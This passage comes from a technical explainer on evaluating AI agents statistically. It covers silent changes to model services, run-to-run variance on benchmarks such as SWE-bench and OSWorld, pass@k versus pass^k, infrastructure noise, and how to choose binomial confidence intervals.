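### When the service changes between trials

The variation described so far leaves the success rate roughly constant, as the coin-toss model requires. But a change to the service can alter the rate, sometimes without the provider noticing.

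Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (September 2025) describes three separate faults that had lowered the quality of Claude's answers over the previous weeks. From August 5, routing software sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer prompts. This affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% at the peak on August 31, after a routine change to how the company distributed traffic. From August 25, a second fault occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that should almost never appear, so Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English answers. The third fault was a compiler bug that sometimes excluded the most probable token from sampling. Anthropic finished the last fixes on September 18.

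The first fault could affect agents unevenly because the routing was "sticky", meaning that follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. Suppose each trial has 31 requests, as in the earlier bug-fixing example, and the chance of going to a wrong server is 16%. With sticky routing, about 16% of trials would run almost entirely on the wrong servers, and the rest would be unaffected. If each request were routed independently, 99.5% of trials would include at least one misrouted request. The share of misrouted requests also depended heavily on the service, and through Amazon Bedrock it never exceeded 0.18% for Sonnet 4.

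Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problem. The company gave several reasons, including that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so benchmark scores may hardly change. It has since begun running quality tests continuously on its production systems. It also said it never lowers a model's quality because of demand or server load.

An agent can change even when the model's API doesn't. In April 2026 Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* described three changes to its coding agent, Claude Code:

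- On March 4 the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, and it reversed this on April 7.
- From March 26 to April 10, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had once been idle for more than an hour.
- From April 16 to April 20, an added instruction told the model to keep its text short. In one evaluation this lowered the scores of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3%.

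An evaluator who tested Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and default settings during those seven weeks could have encountered five different configurations under one model name. Even Anthropic had trouble at first distinguishing the complaints from normal variation in user feedback.

Providers don't always announce changes. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 model endpoints (a model as served by a particular provider) for more than four months. Every hour they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the log probabilities of the reply's first token. These fluctuate slightly between requests, so the researchers looked for a lasting jump in the average. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints and one on xAI's 14.

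Nobody outside the companies could confirm these changes. Two providers told the researchers they couldn't share details, and one of them, Nebius, added that it makes changes regularly. Overall, the suspected changes averaged 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, the chance of at least one change is about 2% during a one-week evaluation and 19% during a three-month one. The chance would be higher for open-weight models from the less stable hosts.

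That method needs log probabilities, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models don't provide. A later method, from Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, needs only the text. It searches for prompts on which two candidates for the first token are nearly tied. At a very low temperature, even a tiny change to the model can make it choose the same one every time, so the near-ties that make answers unstable are also useful for detecting changes. They tested the method on 131 endpoints. It depends on low temperatures, so callers can't use it as designed on models with fixed sampling settings.

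Requesting the same model name gives only limited protection against a change in the model. Some names refer to a snapshot, a dated version that the provider is supposed to leave unchanged, while others are aliases that the provider can point to a newer version. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) found that the alias "gpt-4o" pointed to the snapshot of August 6, 2024, and recommends that later studies request the dated name. With many newer models, callers have less information about the version. In September 2026, *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) sent 200 requests each to six services, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. These three all returned the same undated name used in the request, so the name wouldn't reveal a change in the model.

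Suzuki may have observed such a change. On each of two days, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdict in all five trials of every prompt. Between the two days, though, its verdict changed on one prompt through one of Google's services and on two prompts through the other, under the same model name. Google may have altered the model, the software or the hardware, and a caller can't tell which. Testing on only one day would have missed these changes.

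Running more trials doesn't correct for changes like these. Suppose an agent's success rate is 80% until the provider changes something, and 70% afterwards. An evaluator who runs half the trials before the change and half after it will get an estimate near 75%. With 10,000 trials instead of 100, the estimate will be much closer to 75%, but still about five points too high for the current service. Random errors cancel out in the average because they go in both directions, but the change pushes every later trial in the same direction.

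Changes in the service can also distort comparisons. If an evaluator tests one agent before the service gets worse and an equally good agent afterwards, the second will look inferior. More trials only make the false difference look more certain. When both agents use the same model, the evaluator can avoid this by alternating their trials, so that any change affects both about equally. Alternating helps less when the agents use models from different providers, because a fault at one provider doesn't affect the other's model.

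Comparing the early trials with the late ones can reveal a large change in the success rate, but it is unreliable for detecting a moderate one. With 50 trials in each half and a constant success rate of 75%, the two halves will differ by 10 points or more about 30% of the time. A real drop from 80% to 70% would therefore be hard to distinguish from chance.

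## Experiments that repeat agent runs

Most papers on agents report a score from a single run, with one trial on each task. Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much such a score depends on luck by running one benchmark ten times with each of twelve setups, changing nothing between runs. Within each setup, the best run scored 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points higher than the worst.

The benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 tasks. In each one, the agent tries to resolve a reported issue in a software project, and automated tests check the result. The researchers used three open-weight models: Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (a version of Qwen3-32B fine-tuned for agentic coding), and Mistral's larger Devstral 2. They ran each model in two scaffolds, the minimal nano-agent and the fuller R2E-Gym, and at two temperatures, 0 and the one the model's developers suggest. They ran all 500 tasks ten times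 in each of the twelve setups, for a total of 60,000 trials.

### Ten runs of the same agent

The table gives the average score over ten runs in R2E-Gym, with the standard deviation in brackets. The standard deviation measures how far a single run typically is from that average.

| Model | Suggested temperature | Score at that temperature | Score at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 23.9% (1.4) | 22.3% (1.8) |
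| DeepSWE-preview | 1.0 | 34.4% (1.5) | 19.2% (1.5) |
| Devstral 2 | 0.2 | 34.9% (1.5) | 35.4% (1.7) |

Across all twelve setups, the standard deviation ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two runs of the same agent differ by 2 points or more about a third of the time. Bjarnason and colleagues warn that an improvement of 2 or 3 points based on one run may be due entirely to chance.

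The standard deviation is better for comparing studies than the gap between the best and worst run, because that gap tends to grow with the number of runs. Ten runs typically span about three standard deviations and a hundred would span about five, even though each run is just as reliable.

Temperature 0 didn't make the scores steadier. Bjarnason and colleagues report that the variation sometimes grew. For Qwen3-32B in nano-agent, for instance, the standard deviation rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points. That increase could easily be chance, because a standard deviation estimated from ten runs is typically off by about a quarter. But if temperature 0 had removed most of the randomness, the drop would have been obvious. Rounding differences between identical requests, perhaps together with variation in the tools and the environment, were evidently enough to keep the agents' results varying.

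At temperature 0, DeepSWE-preview's average score fell by 15 points in R2E-Gym and from 31.4% to 20.4% in nano-agent. Temperature therefore changes the success rate as well as the spread around it. In R2E-Gym, DeepSWE-preview scored 10 points higher than Qwen3-32B, the model it was fine-tuned from, at the suggested temperatures, but lower at temperature 0. An evaluator who had chosen temperature 0 to get a cleaner comparison would have concluded that fine-tuning made the model worse.

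Bjarnason and colleagues think random exploration helps DeepSWE-preview solve problems. The model may also get stuck in loops at low temperatures, as Google warned Gemini 3 could. Devstral 2 scored about the same at both temperatures, which is less surprising because its suggested temperature is only 0.2.

The choice of scaffold affected success rates far more than random variation between runs did. At its suggested temperature, Devstral 2 solved 63.5% of the tasks with the nano-agent scaffold and 34.9% with R2E-Gym, a gap large enough to detect with fewer than ten runs.

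### How early two attempts diverge

Bjarnason and colleagues also compared pairs of trials on the same task to find the first token at which they differed. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median was token 5 at a temperature of 1.0 and token 56 at a temperature of 0. For Qwen3-32B, it was token 9 at the suggested temperature and token 32 at a temperature of 0. The first difference always came within the first 1% of the trajectory, which is the full record of the model's text and the tools' replies.

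In one example, the task was to add a method to the Paginator class in Django, a framework for building websites, so that a program could loop over its pages. Two trials of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. The reasoning diverged at token 94, with "Let me search for the Paginator class" in one trial and "Let me check the Django source code" in the other.

The first agent then searched a single file whose location it had assumed, and the second searched the whole directory. Both found the right file. The first failed because it put the new method in the wrong place, which broke the file's syntax. The second looked at more of the surrounding code, found the correct place and succeeded.

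A trivial difference in wording could plausibly grow into a different result this way. But the two trials don't establish that token 94 caused the different results, because each had many later chances to go right or wrong. To test that, a researcher would have to restart the agent many times from each version of the sentence and compare the two success rates, which might be nearly equal.

Trials can also diverge early without affecting the result. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra clean up the same spreadsheet of film titles five times. All five trials earned full marks, though they took 7, 6, 5, 6 and 2 batches of actions. In the longest trial the agent typed a separate formula into one row after another, and in the shortest it selected all the rows and filled them at once.

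Bjarnason and colleagues expect results to vary more as tasks get longer, because early differences have more time to grow. That seems right for tasks where mistakes are hard to undo. But if an agent checks its work and can start again, a longer task gives it more chances to recover from mistakes as well as to make them.

### Small benchmarks and overlooked settings

Scores vary more when a benchmark has few tasks. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine small open-weight reasoning models on mathematics, with 20 runs per model, each using a new random seed. Two of their three problem sets, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, have only 30 and 40 problems, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 or 2.5 percentage points, respectively.

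They put the standard deviation at 5 to 15 points. The upper figure is too high for a standard deviation if the trials are independent. The score on 30 problems varies most when the success rate is 50% on every problem, and even then the standard deviation is only

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 30) = 0.091, or 9.1 points.

The 15 points are more likely the gap between the best and worst of 20 runs, which would correspond to a standard deviation of about 4 points. Even then, chance would typically shift a run's score by more than the value of one problem.

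Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on sets this small. They also tested several models that developers had built from DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and reported as better. On AIME 2024, all the improvements fell within the spread of the original model's own scores. Larger question sets reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) compared four reasoning models on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Over 30 runs each, the models' scores overlapped so much that a single run of each could have reversed their ranking.

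Averages become steady with enough repetition. In *Evaluation is All You Need*, Sun, Lin and colleagues (2025) had four reasoning models from DeepSeek attempt every question 64 times, then repeated the experiment with identical settings. The two averages were within 0.1 points of each other in eight of twelve comparisons, and the largest difference was 1.4 points. Because so little noise remained, they could measure the effect of details that published evaluations rarely mention.

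| What they changed | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Order of the options, or position of the correct one, in multiple-choice science questions | Mostly over 5 points |
| Version of the mathematics problems, which differ in how they describe diagrams | Up to 3.9 points |
| Instruction before or after the question | Under 2 points |
| Model split across two GPUs instead of running on one | Under 2 points, in no consistent direction |

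Some evaluation software always lists the correct answer first, and the models scored higher with that ordering. Running 64 attempts per question did not change this advantage, because the ordering biased every attempt in the same direction. Two evaluators could therefore each run enough trials for their averages to stabilize and still differ by 5 points.

### Which tasks change their outcome

Scores in the SWE-bench experiment varied less between runs than they would have if all 500 tasks had been equally hard. Devstral 2 solved 63.5% of the tasks in nano-agent at its suggested temperature. If it had had a 63.5% chance of solving each task, the standard deviation of its scores across runs would have been 2.2 points, but it was 1.1. The agent must therefore have nearly always solved many of the tasks and nearly always failed many others, and such tasks add little to the variation.

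Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k trials on a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed, both averaged over the tasks. Pass@1 is the ordinary success rate. Bjarnason and colleagues ran ten trials per task, so they could estimate pass@5 and pass^5 from every possible choice of five trials from the ten. There are 252 such choices. If a task has four successes, 246 of the choices include at least one success and none consists only of successes, so the task counts as 97.6% towards pass@5 and zero towards pass^5.

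The table compares DeepSWE-preview, run in R2E-Gym at temperature 1.0, with a hypothetical agent that has the same chance of success on every task.

| | Pass@1 | Pass@5 | Pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Same average, all tasks equally hard | 34.4% | 88% | 0.5% |

If someone picks a task at random and runs five trials, there's a 15.5% chance that all succeed, a 47.1% chance that none do, and a 37.4% chance of mixed results. For Devstral 2 in nano-agent, the chance of mixed results was 27.1%. The paper's introduction gives 24.9 points as the largest gap between the optimistic and pessimistic measures, but that figure is the largest gain from pass@1 to pass@5, and the gap between pass@5 and pass^5 is wider.

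Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) looked at the variation task by task in *AgentLens*. Their benchmark runs each of 16 everyday coding scenarios once with a neutral simulated user and once with a rude one, for a total of 32 tasks. They ran the open-weight model GLM-5.1 five times on their own servers, choosing it as a middling model that would succeed often but not dependably.

| Trials passed out of 5 | Number of tasks |
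|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 15 |

All the observed variation in passing came from the 16 tasks in the middle rows. Podivilov and colleagues call them "a small set of unstable points", though they are half of the benchmark. With more trials, more tasks would probably have had mixed results, since some of the 15 that always passed may have done so by luck.

The researchers consider the benchmark stable because its quality index had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale. The index averages six scores: five from language models that judge the agent's work, and the share of tasks that passed the automatic checks. The counts in the table imply that this share alone has a standard deviation of about 6 points from run to run. Averaging it with five steadier scores hides most of that variation, even though the researchers attribute 60.5% of the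 variation in the index to the automatic checks. For a user who mainly cares whether the code works, the 6-point figure is more relevant.

On very hard tasks, a pass-or-fail score can hide all the variation between trials. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 106 long office jobs, most of which involve several web applications. A job counts as done only if every checkpoint passes, but the agent also receives a partial score. These are the partial scores from three trials on each of two jobs, a personnel complaint and an expense claim.

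| Model | Job | First trial | Second trial | Third trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Complaint | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Expenses | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Expenses | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | Expenses | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

All twelve trials failed under the strict rule, so an evaluator who recorded only successes would have found all four agents perfectly consistent. The best agents in the study completed only 3.8% of the jobs. When success is that rare, partial scores give a better idea of how much an agent's work varies, but they don't show how often it will finish a job.

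Shi and colleagues picked these cases as illustrations, so they are probably more extreme than usual. For the four models they tested repeatedly on the whole benchmark, taking the best of three attempts raised the average partial score by about 8 points. They attribute the swings to early choices that are hard to reverse. An agent that uses 50 steps on one unfamiliar form may have too few left for the rest of the job. They rule out the environment because they reset every application to the same state before each trial. A reset doesn't control how quickly pages load, though, so the environment may still have contributed a little.

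### Memory limits and crashes

Repeating runs on one set of machines can't show how those machines affect the score. Anthropic noticed this problem when its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents, didn't match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors.

The benchmark recommends an amount of processing power and memory for each task. Anthropic's system stopped a trial as soon as it exceeded its allowance, whereas the service behind the leaderboard let trials exceed theirs briefly. *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* (Segato, 2026) reports that Anthropic then tested six limits with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks.

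| Limit | Infrastructure errors | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | Starting point |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | No clear change |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Tripling the memory allowance prevented most of the crashes but hardly raised the success rate, because most of the trials that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit reduced errors by another 1.6 points but raised the success rate by almost 4, so the extra memory must have done more than prevent crashes.

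In one task, the agent has to fit a Bayesian network, a kind of statistical model. Some models begin by installing the usual data-science libraries, and under a strict memory limit they run out of memory before they start writing the solution. Others program the mathematics from scratch, which needs very little memory, so a strict limit favours them. Both approaches work under a generous limit.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each and varied the memory. Five times the usual memory raised the score by 1.54 points. That is about one standard deviation of a single run in Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment, but averaging ten runs on a cluster with tight memory limits wouldn't remove the error, because all ten scores would be too low.

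Segato advises scepticism about leaderboard leads of less than 3 points unless the two setups are documented and matched. Terminal-Bench's maintainers have since used Anthropic's method to set the resource limits for version 4.0. They first ran the tasks with ample resources, then chose limits that didn't affect the scores.

Anthropic also had the impression that success rates change with the time of day, possibly because the API responds more slowly when it is busy. The company hasn't measured this. Segato recommends spreading runs over several days and times of day to average out such effects, which is sensible as long as the provider doesn't change the model in the meantime.

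### Closed reasoning models

Most of the repeated runs above used open-weight models whose temperature the researchers could set. The coding experiment also used models that solved at most about 64% of the tasks, which is weak by the standards of late 2026. Its standard deviations may not apply to a closed reasoning model with fixed sampling settings. A few studies have repeated trials with such models, usually as a side check, and their results suggest that the newest models can be considerably more consistent.

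Aggarwal and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra five times, at low reasoning effort, on 50 tasks from OSWorld, which tests whether an agent can operate a desktop computer. It scored 87.6% in the first run and 91.6% in each of the other four. Its score on 48 tasks was identical in every run, and it failed each of the other two once, in the first run. Those two failures may have occurred in the same run by chance, which would happen one time in five if they were unrelated, or something may have disturbed that run.

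The standard deviation of GPT-6 Astra's scores was 1.8 points, as high as any that Bjarnason and colleagues found. But their benchmark had 500 tasks, ten times as many, and the standard deviation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks. On 500 tasks of the same kind, GPT-6 Astra's would be about 0.6 points.

Part of this consistency comes from the tasks, since an agent that scores 91% has few left where its results could vary. Consistency also depends on the environment. When the researchers sped up the connection between the agent and the desktop, so that a screenshot could arrive before a menu had opened, the number of tasks with varying scores rose from two to five.

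*One Success Isn't Reliability* reports the largest set of repeated trials on closed models, with 20 trials on each of 507 office tasks. Claude Opus 5, whose API rejects custom sampling settings, succeeded in 66.5% of trials and passed all 20 on 47.5% of the tasks. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, succeeded in 57.4% of trials but passed all 20 on only 17.6% of the tasks.

The published figures also imply how much a single run over all 507 tasks would vary. A trial on a task with success rate p has a variance of p(1 − p), and the average of this quantity over the tasks is

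average of p(1 − p) = P(1 − P) − V

where P is the overall success rate and V is the variance of the success rates from one task to another. For Claude Opus 5, P(1 − P) is 0.223. The standard error across tasks, 1.91 points, gives a V of 0.185. The difference is 0.038, or 0.040 after a small correction for having only 20 trials per task. Dividing by 507 and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.9 points for one run.

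The same average implies that two trials on a randomly chosen task have a 92% chance (1 − 2 × 0.040) of having the same outcome.

| Model | Success rate | Standard deviation of one run | Chance that two trials agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 0.9 points | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 1.4 points | 81% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 1.4 points | 80% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 0.8 points | 93% |
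| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 57.4% | 1.6 points | 74% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 have almost the same success rate, but a second trial disagrees with the first on 7% of tasks for GPT-6 Astra and 26% for Kimi K3. GPT-6 Astra's consistency can't be due to easy tasks, since it failed more than 40% of its trials. It mostly fails the same tasks every time, which makes its success rate easier to measure but also means that trying again rarely helps.

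These standard deviations come from the coin-toss model, so an outage or a change to the service during the experiment would make real runs vary more. The table also doesn't show what causes the difference between models. It could be their training, their reasoning effort or the hidden sampling settings.

Runs with the same total score can also differ in their individual answers, so comparing only totals can misjudge which model is more consistent. In *CatchBench* (2026), models read 126 records of agents at work and had to name a particular step in each. Claude Opus 5 scored 45.2% in both of two runs through the same service, yet named a different step in 9 of the 126 records. GPT-6 Astra scored 47.6% and 50.0% but changed its answer in only six.

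Repeated runs sometimes show no variation. In *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026), agents extracted information from technical datasheets, and the researchers checked 25 claims. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 passed all 25 in every repeat. A Qwen model kept the same verdict on only 13, because different trials ended without submitting an answer in each repeat. The researchers traced this to a known conflict between the model's reasoning mode and the software that served it, so the changing verdicts reflected a software fault rather than the model's randomness. With reasoning switched off, Qwen passed 25, 24 and 24 claims across repeats.

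Many of these checks consist of two or three runs, which is very few for measuring a spread. A standard deviation estimated from three runs is typically off by almost half. *ORAgentBench* (2026) reports the variation of DeepSeek-V4-Pro over three runs on planning and scheduling problems, but one of the three was chosen because it was the closest to the results in the paper's main table. Choosing a run this way tends to make the agent look more consistent than it is.

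## How precisely n trials fix one success rate

If an agent succeeds in 7 of 10 trials on a task, its true success rate on that task is probably between 40% and 90%. With 40 trials, the range would be roughly half as wide, and narrowing it to 5 points on either side takes nearly 400 trials. These figures come from the coin-toss model and apply only to the repeated task.

### The standard error

Count a success as 1 and a failure as 0, so that the average result of a trial is p. With probability p a trial gives 1, which is 1 − p away from the average. With probability 1 − p it gives 0, which is p away. The variance of one trial is the average of the squared distances:

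p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p(1 − p)

The variances of independent trials add up, so the number of successes in n trials has a variance of np(1 − p). Turning that number into a share means dividing it by n, which divides the variance by n² and leaves p(1 − p)/n. The square root is the standard error, roughly how far the observed success rate typically falls from the true one:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

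For a success rate of p = 0.7, the standard error is 14.5 percentage points with 10 trials, 7.2 with 40 and 1.4 with 1,000. Halving the standard error takes four times as many trials.

The standard error also depends on p. With 100 trials, it is 5 points at a success rate of 50%, 3 points at 90% and 1 point at 99%. At 99%, the standard error is about as large as the failure rate, so an estimate of the failure rate can easily be zero or twice the true value.

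### Four ways to compute an interval

An evaluator can't use this formula directly because it contains p, the rate they are trying to find. Four common methods don't require knowing p. In the formulas below, x is the number of successes, p̂ is the observed success rate x/n, and z is 1.96, because 95% of a normal distribution (the bell curve) lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean.

The simplest method is to put p̂ in place of p. The result is the Wald interval, which most introductory textbooks teach:

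p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂) / n)

For 7 successes in 10 trials, the 95% interval is 70% plus or minus 28 points, or 42% to 98%. The method treats the observed rate as normally distributed and uses the standard error at p̂ to approximate the standard error at p. The second approximation fails completely when all 10 trials succeed. The estimated standard error is then zero, so the interval contains only 100%, even though 10 successes don't prove that the agent never fails.

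The Wilson interval keeps the first approximation and drops the second. For every possible value of p, the evaluator computes the standard error from that value and checks whether the observed rate is within 1.96 standard errors of it. The interval contains all the values that pass:

|p̂ − p| ≤ z√(p(1 − p) / n)

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in p, and its two solutions are the limits of the interval:

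(p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n)

For 7 successes in 10 trials, the interval runs from 40% to 89%. Its midpoint is 64% rather than the observed 70% because the extra terms move it towards 50%, as adding about two successes and two failures to the data would. For 10 successes in 10 trials, the interval runs from 72% to 100%.

The Clopper-Pearson interval needs no normal approximation, because it uses the exact probabilities of the coin-toss model. Its lower limit is the value of p at which x or more successes would occur 2.5% of the time, and its upper limit is the value at which x or fewer would:

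Σ_{k=x..n} C(n, k) p_low^k (1 − p_low)^(n − k) = 0.025

Σ_{k=0..x} C(n, k) p_high^k (1 − p_high)^(n − k) = 0.025

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n trials. For 7 of 10, the limits are 35% and 93%. For 10 of 10, the first equation reduces to p_low^10 = 0.025, which gives a lower limit of 69%.

The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian. The evaluator starts with a probability distribution for p, called the prior, and updates it with the data to get the posterior. The Jeffreys prior is the Beta(½, ½) distribution, which favours rates near 0 and 1 somewhat over those in the middle. After x successes in n trials, the posterior is Beta(x + ½, n − x + ½). The interval runs from the posterior's 2.5th to its 97.5th percentile, except that the upper limit is 100% when every trial succeeds and the lower limit is 0% when every trial fails.

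| Method | 7 successes in 10 | 10 successes in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 42% to 98% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 40% to 89% | 72% to 100% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 35% to 93% | 69% to 100% |
| Jeffreys | 39% to 91% | 78% to 100% |

The exact limits don't mean much, because they depend on the method used to compute them. For 7 successes in 10 trials, the Wilson interval just excludes a true rate of 90%, while the other three intervals include it.

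### How many trials for a given precision

The next table gives Wilson intervals for different numbers of trials. The half-width is the distance from the middle of the interval to either end.

| Trials | Half-width when about 50% succeed | Interval when 80% succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33 points | 38% to 96% |
| 10 | 26 points | 49% to 94% |
| 20 | 20 points | 58% to 92% |
| 50 | 13 points | 67% to 89% |
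| 100 | 10 points | 71% to 87% |

Five trials can distinguish an agent that almost always succeeds from one that almost never does, but not much else. Even if an agent succeeds in 16 of 20 trials, its true success rate could be below 60% or above 90%.

To plan an evaluation, one can turn the Wald formula around. If the half-width should be at most ε, then z√(p(1 − p)/n) ≤ ε, and solving for n gives

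n ≥ z² p(1 − p) / ε²

*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) uses this formula to choose its trial counts. It sets p to 0.5, where the standard error is largest, which gives about 0.96/ε² trials.

| Half-width | Trials if p = 0.5 | Trials if p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 25 | 9 |
| 10 points | 97 | 35 |
| 5 points | 385 | 139 |
| 2 points | 2,401 | 865 |

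When p is near 0.5, the Wilson interval reaches the same half-width with about four fewer trials, which matters only in the first row. The 9 in that row is too low to rely on, because the normal approximation is poor with so few trials and such a high success rate. The second column is safer for planning, because an evaluator who already knew p was 0.9 would have little reason to run the test.

More precise estimates quickly get expensive. At 80 cents a trial, as in the earlier example of testing a prompt change, 25 trials cost $20 and 385 cost $308. Agent trials with dozens of model calls can cost far more.

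### Does a 95% interval contain the true rate 95% of the time?

The coverage of an interval method is the share of repetitions in which the interval contains the true value. Suppose p is 0.5 and the evaluator runs 10 trials. The 95% Wald interval contains 0.5 exactly when there are 3 to 7 successes. This happens 89% of the time, so the interval's coverage is 89% instead of 95%.

The Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals also contain 0.5 when there are 2 or 8 successes, which raises their coverage to 98%. None of these methods can have exactly 95% coverage here, because the number of successes is a whole number. The interval for each possible count either contains 0.5 or doesn't, so coverage changes in jumps.

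Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, computed how the jumps affect the Wald interval and found that it is erratic even with many trials and moderate success rates. Statisticians already knew that it performs badly with few trials or extreme rates.

| True rate | Trials | Coverage of the 95% Wald interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17 | 95.1% |
| 50% | 18 | 90.4% |
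| 50% | 40 | 91.9% |
| 20% | 30 | 94.6% |
| 20% | 98 | 92.8% |
| 0.5% | 591 | 94.5% |
| 0.5% | 592 | 79.2% |

The last two rows are correct, though they look like a misprint. If exactly one event occurs, the upper limit of the Wald interval is 0.5006% with 591 trials, just above the true rate, and 0.4997% with 592, just below it. So with 592 trials, the interval for a count of one misses the true rate, and that count comes up about 15% of the time.

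Textbooks often allow the Wald interval if the expected numbers of successes and failures are both at least 5. With 40 trials and a true rate of 50%, both are 20, but the coverage is only 91.9%. Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for up to 40 trials. For more than 40, they suggest the Agresti-Coull interval because it is the easiest to present. Its simplest form adds two successes and two failures to the data and then applies the Wald formula. For 7 successes in 10 trials, it gives 39% to 89%, almost the same as Wilson.

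The Wald interval has poor coverage and is often wider than the alternatives. For 7 successes in 10 trials, it is 57 percentage points wide, compared with 50 for the Wilson interval. *Confidence Intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions* (2002), a more theoretical companion paper by the same three statisticians, shows that the Wilson and Jeffreys intervals are shorter on average than the Wald interval except when p is near 0 or 1.

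Evaluations of language models nevertheless often use the Wald interval. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested it on simulated evaluations in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (the CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation). They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1, and for each one simulated 200 evaluations at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 in all. Within an evaluation, each question had one pass-or-fail result and the same success probability, so the mathematics is the same as for repeated trials on one task.

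With 100 questions, the 95% Wald intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, a modest shortfall equivalent to using a multiplier of 1.78 instead of 1.96 in a well-calibrated interval. Coverage is much worse with very few questions. If the true rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, there is a 50% chance that three trials all succeed or all fail. The Wald interval then has zero width and misses the true rate, so its coverage is at most 50%.

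The bootstrap, a popular general-purpose method, also did badly. It draws new samples at random from the observed results, with replacement, and measures how much their averages vary. If all 10 observed trials succeeded, every new sample contains only successes, so the interval again has zero width. In simulations run for *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), the bootstrap interval covered the true rate 69% of the time with 15 results, and the Wilson interval 96%. With 100 results, the figures were 91% and 95%.

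Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. In their full title, they advise against the normal approximation with "fewer than a few hundred datapoints", but they deliberately set no threshold above which it becomes safe. Evaluators don't need such a threshold, because the alternatives are about as easy to compute and no worse with large samples. SciPy, a standard Python library, can compute both the Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals.

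The Wilson interval can miss a very reliable agent's true success rate more often than its stated level implies. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), on evaluating agents that operate computers, describes the interval's coverage as near the stated level even with three trials, which is true on average over all success rates but not at each one. Suppose an agent succeeds 98.3% of the time and is tested on 10 trials. If any trial fails, the Wilson interval ends at or below 98.2% and misses the true rate. This happens 16% of the time, so the coverage is only 84%. Brown and colleagues found similar dips close to 0 and 1 for any number of trials, and they offer a modified interval that removes them.

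The Clopper-Pearson interval's coverage never dips below 95%. Brown and colleagues consider it "wastefully conservative" because its coverage is often well above 95%, which makes its intervals longer. For 7 successes in 10 trials, it is 59 points wide, compared with 50 for the Wilson interval.

Other statisticians objected in comments published with the paper. George Casella wrote that "when you say 95% you should mean 95%!" Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta preferred an interval that contains the true rate more often than promised to one that contains it less often. They recommended refined exact intervals, which guarantee 95% coverage but are shorter than Clopper-Pearson. With 25 trials, the Jeffreys interval was at most 2.5 points shorter on average than these refined intervals. Brown and colleagues replied that an interval should aim for about 95% coverage, since most statistical models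 are only approximately true. They also thought the exact intervals' extra length, up to about 10%, was not negligible.

The choice of interval matters less than the number of trials, and it depends on what happens if the interval is wrong. A Wilson interval is fine for describing how well an agent did. If a company will release an agent only when the lower limit is above some threshold, a guarantee that the error rate stays within the stated 5% is probably worth a few extra points of width.

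### Should the evaluator use a prior?

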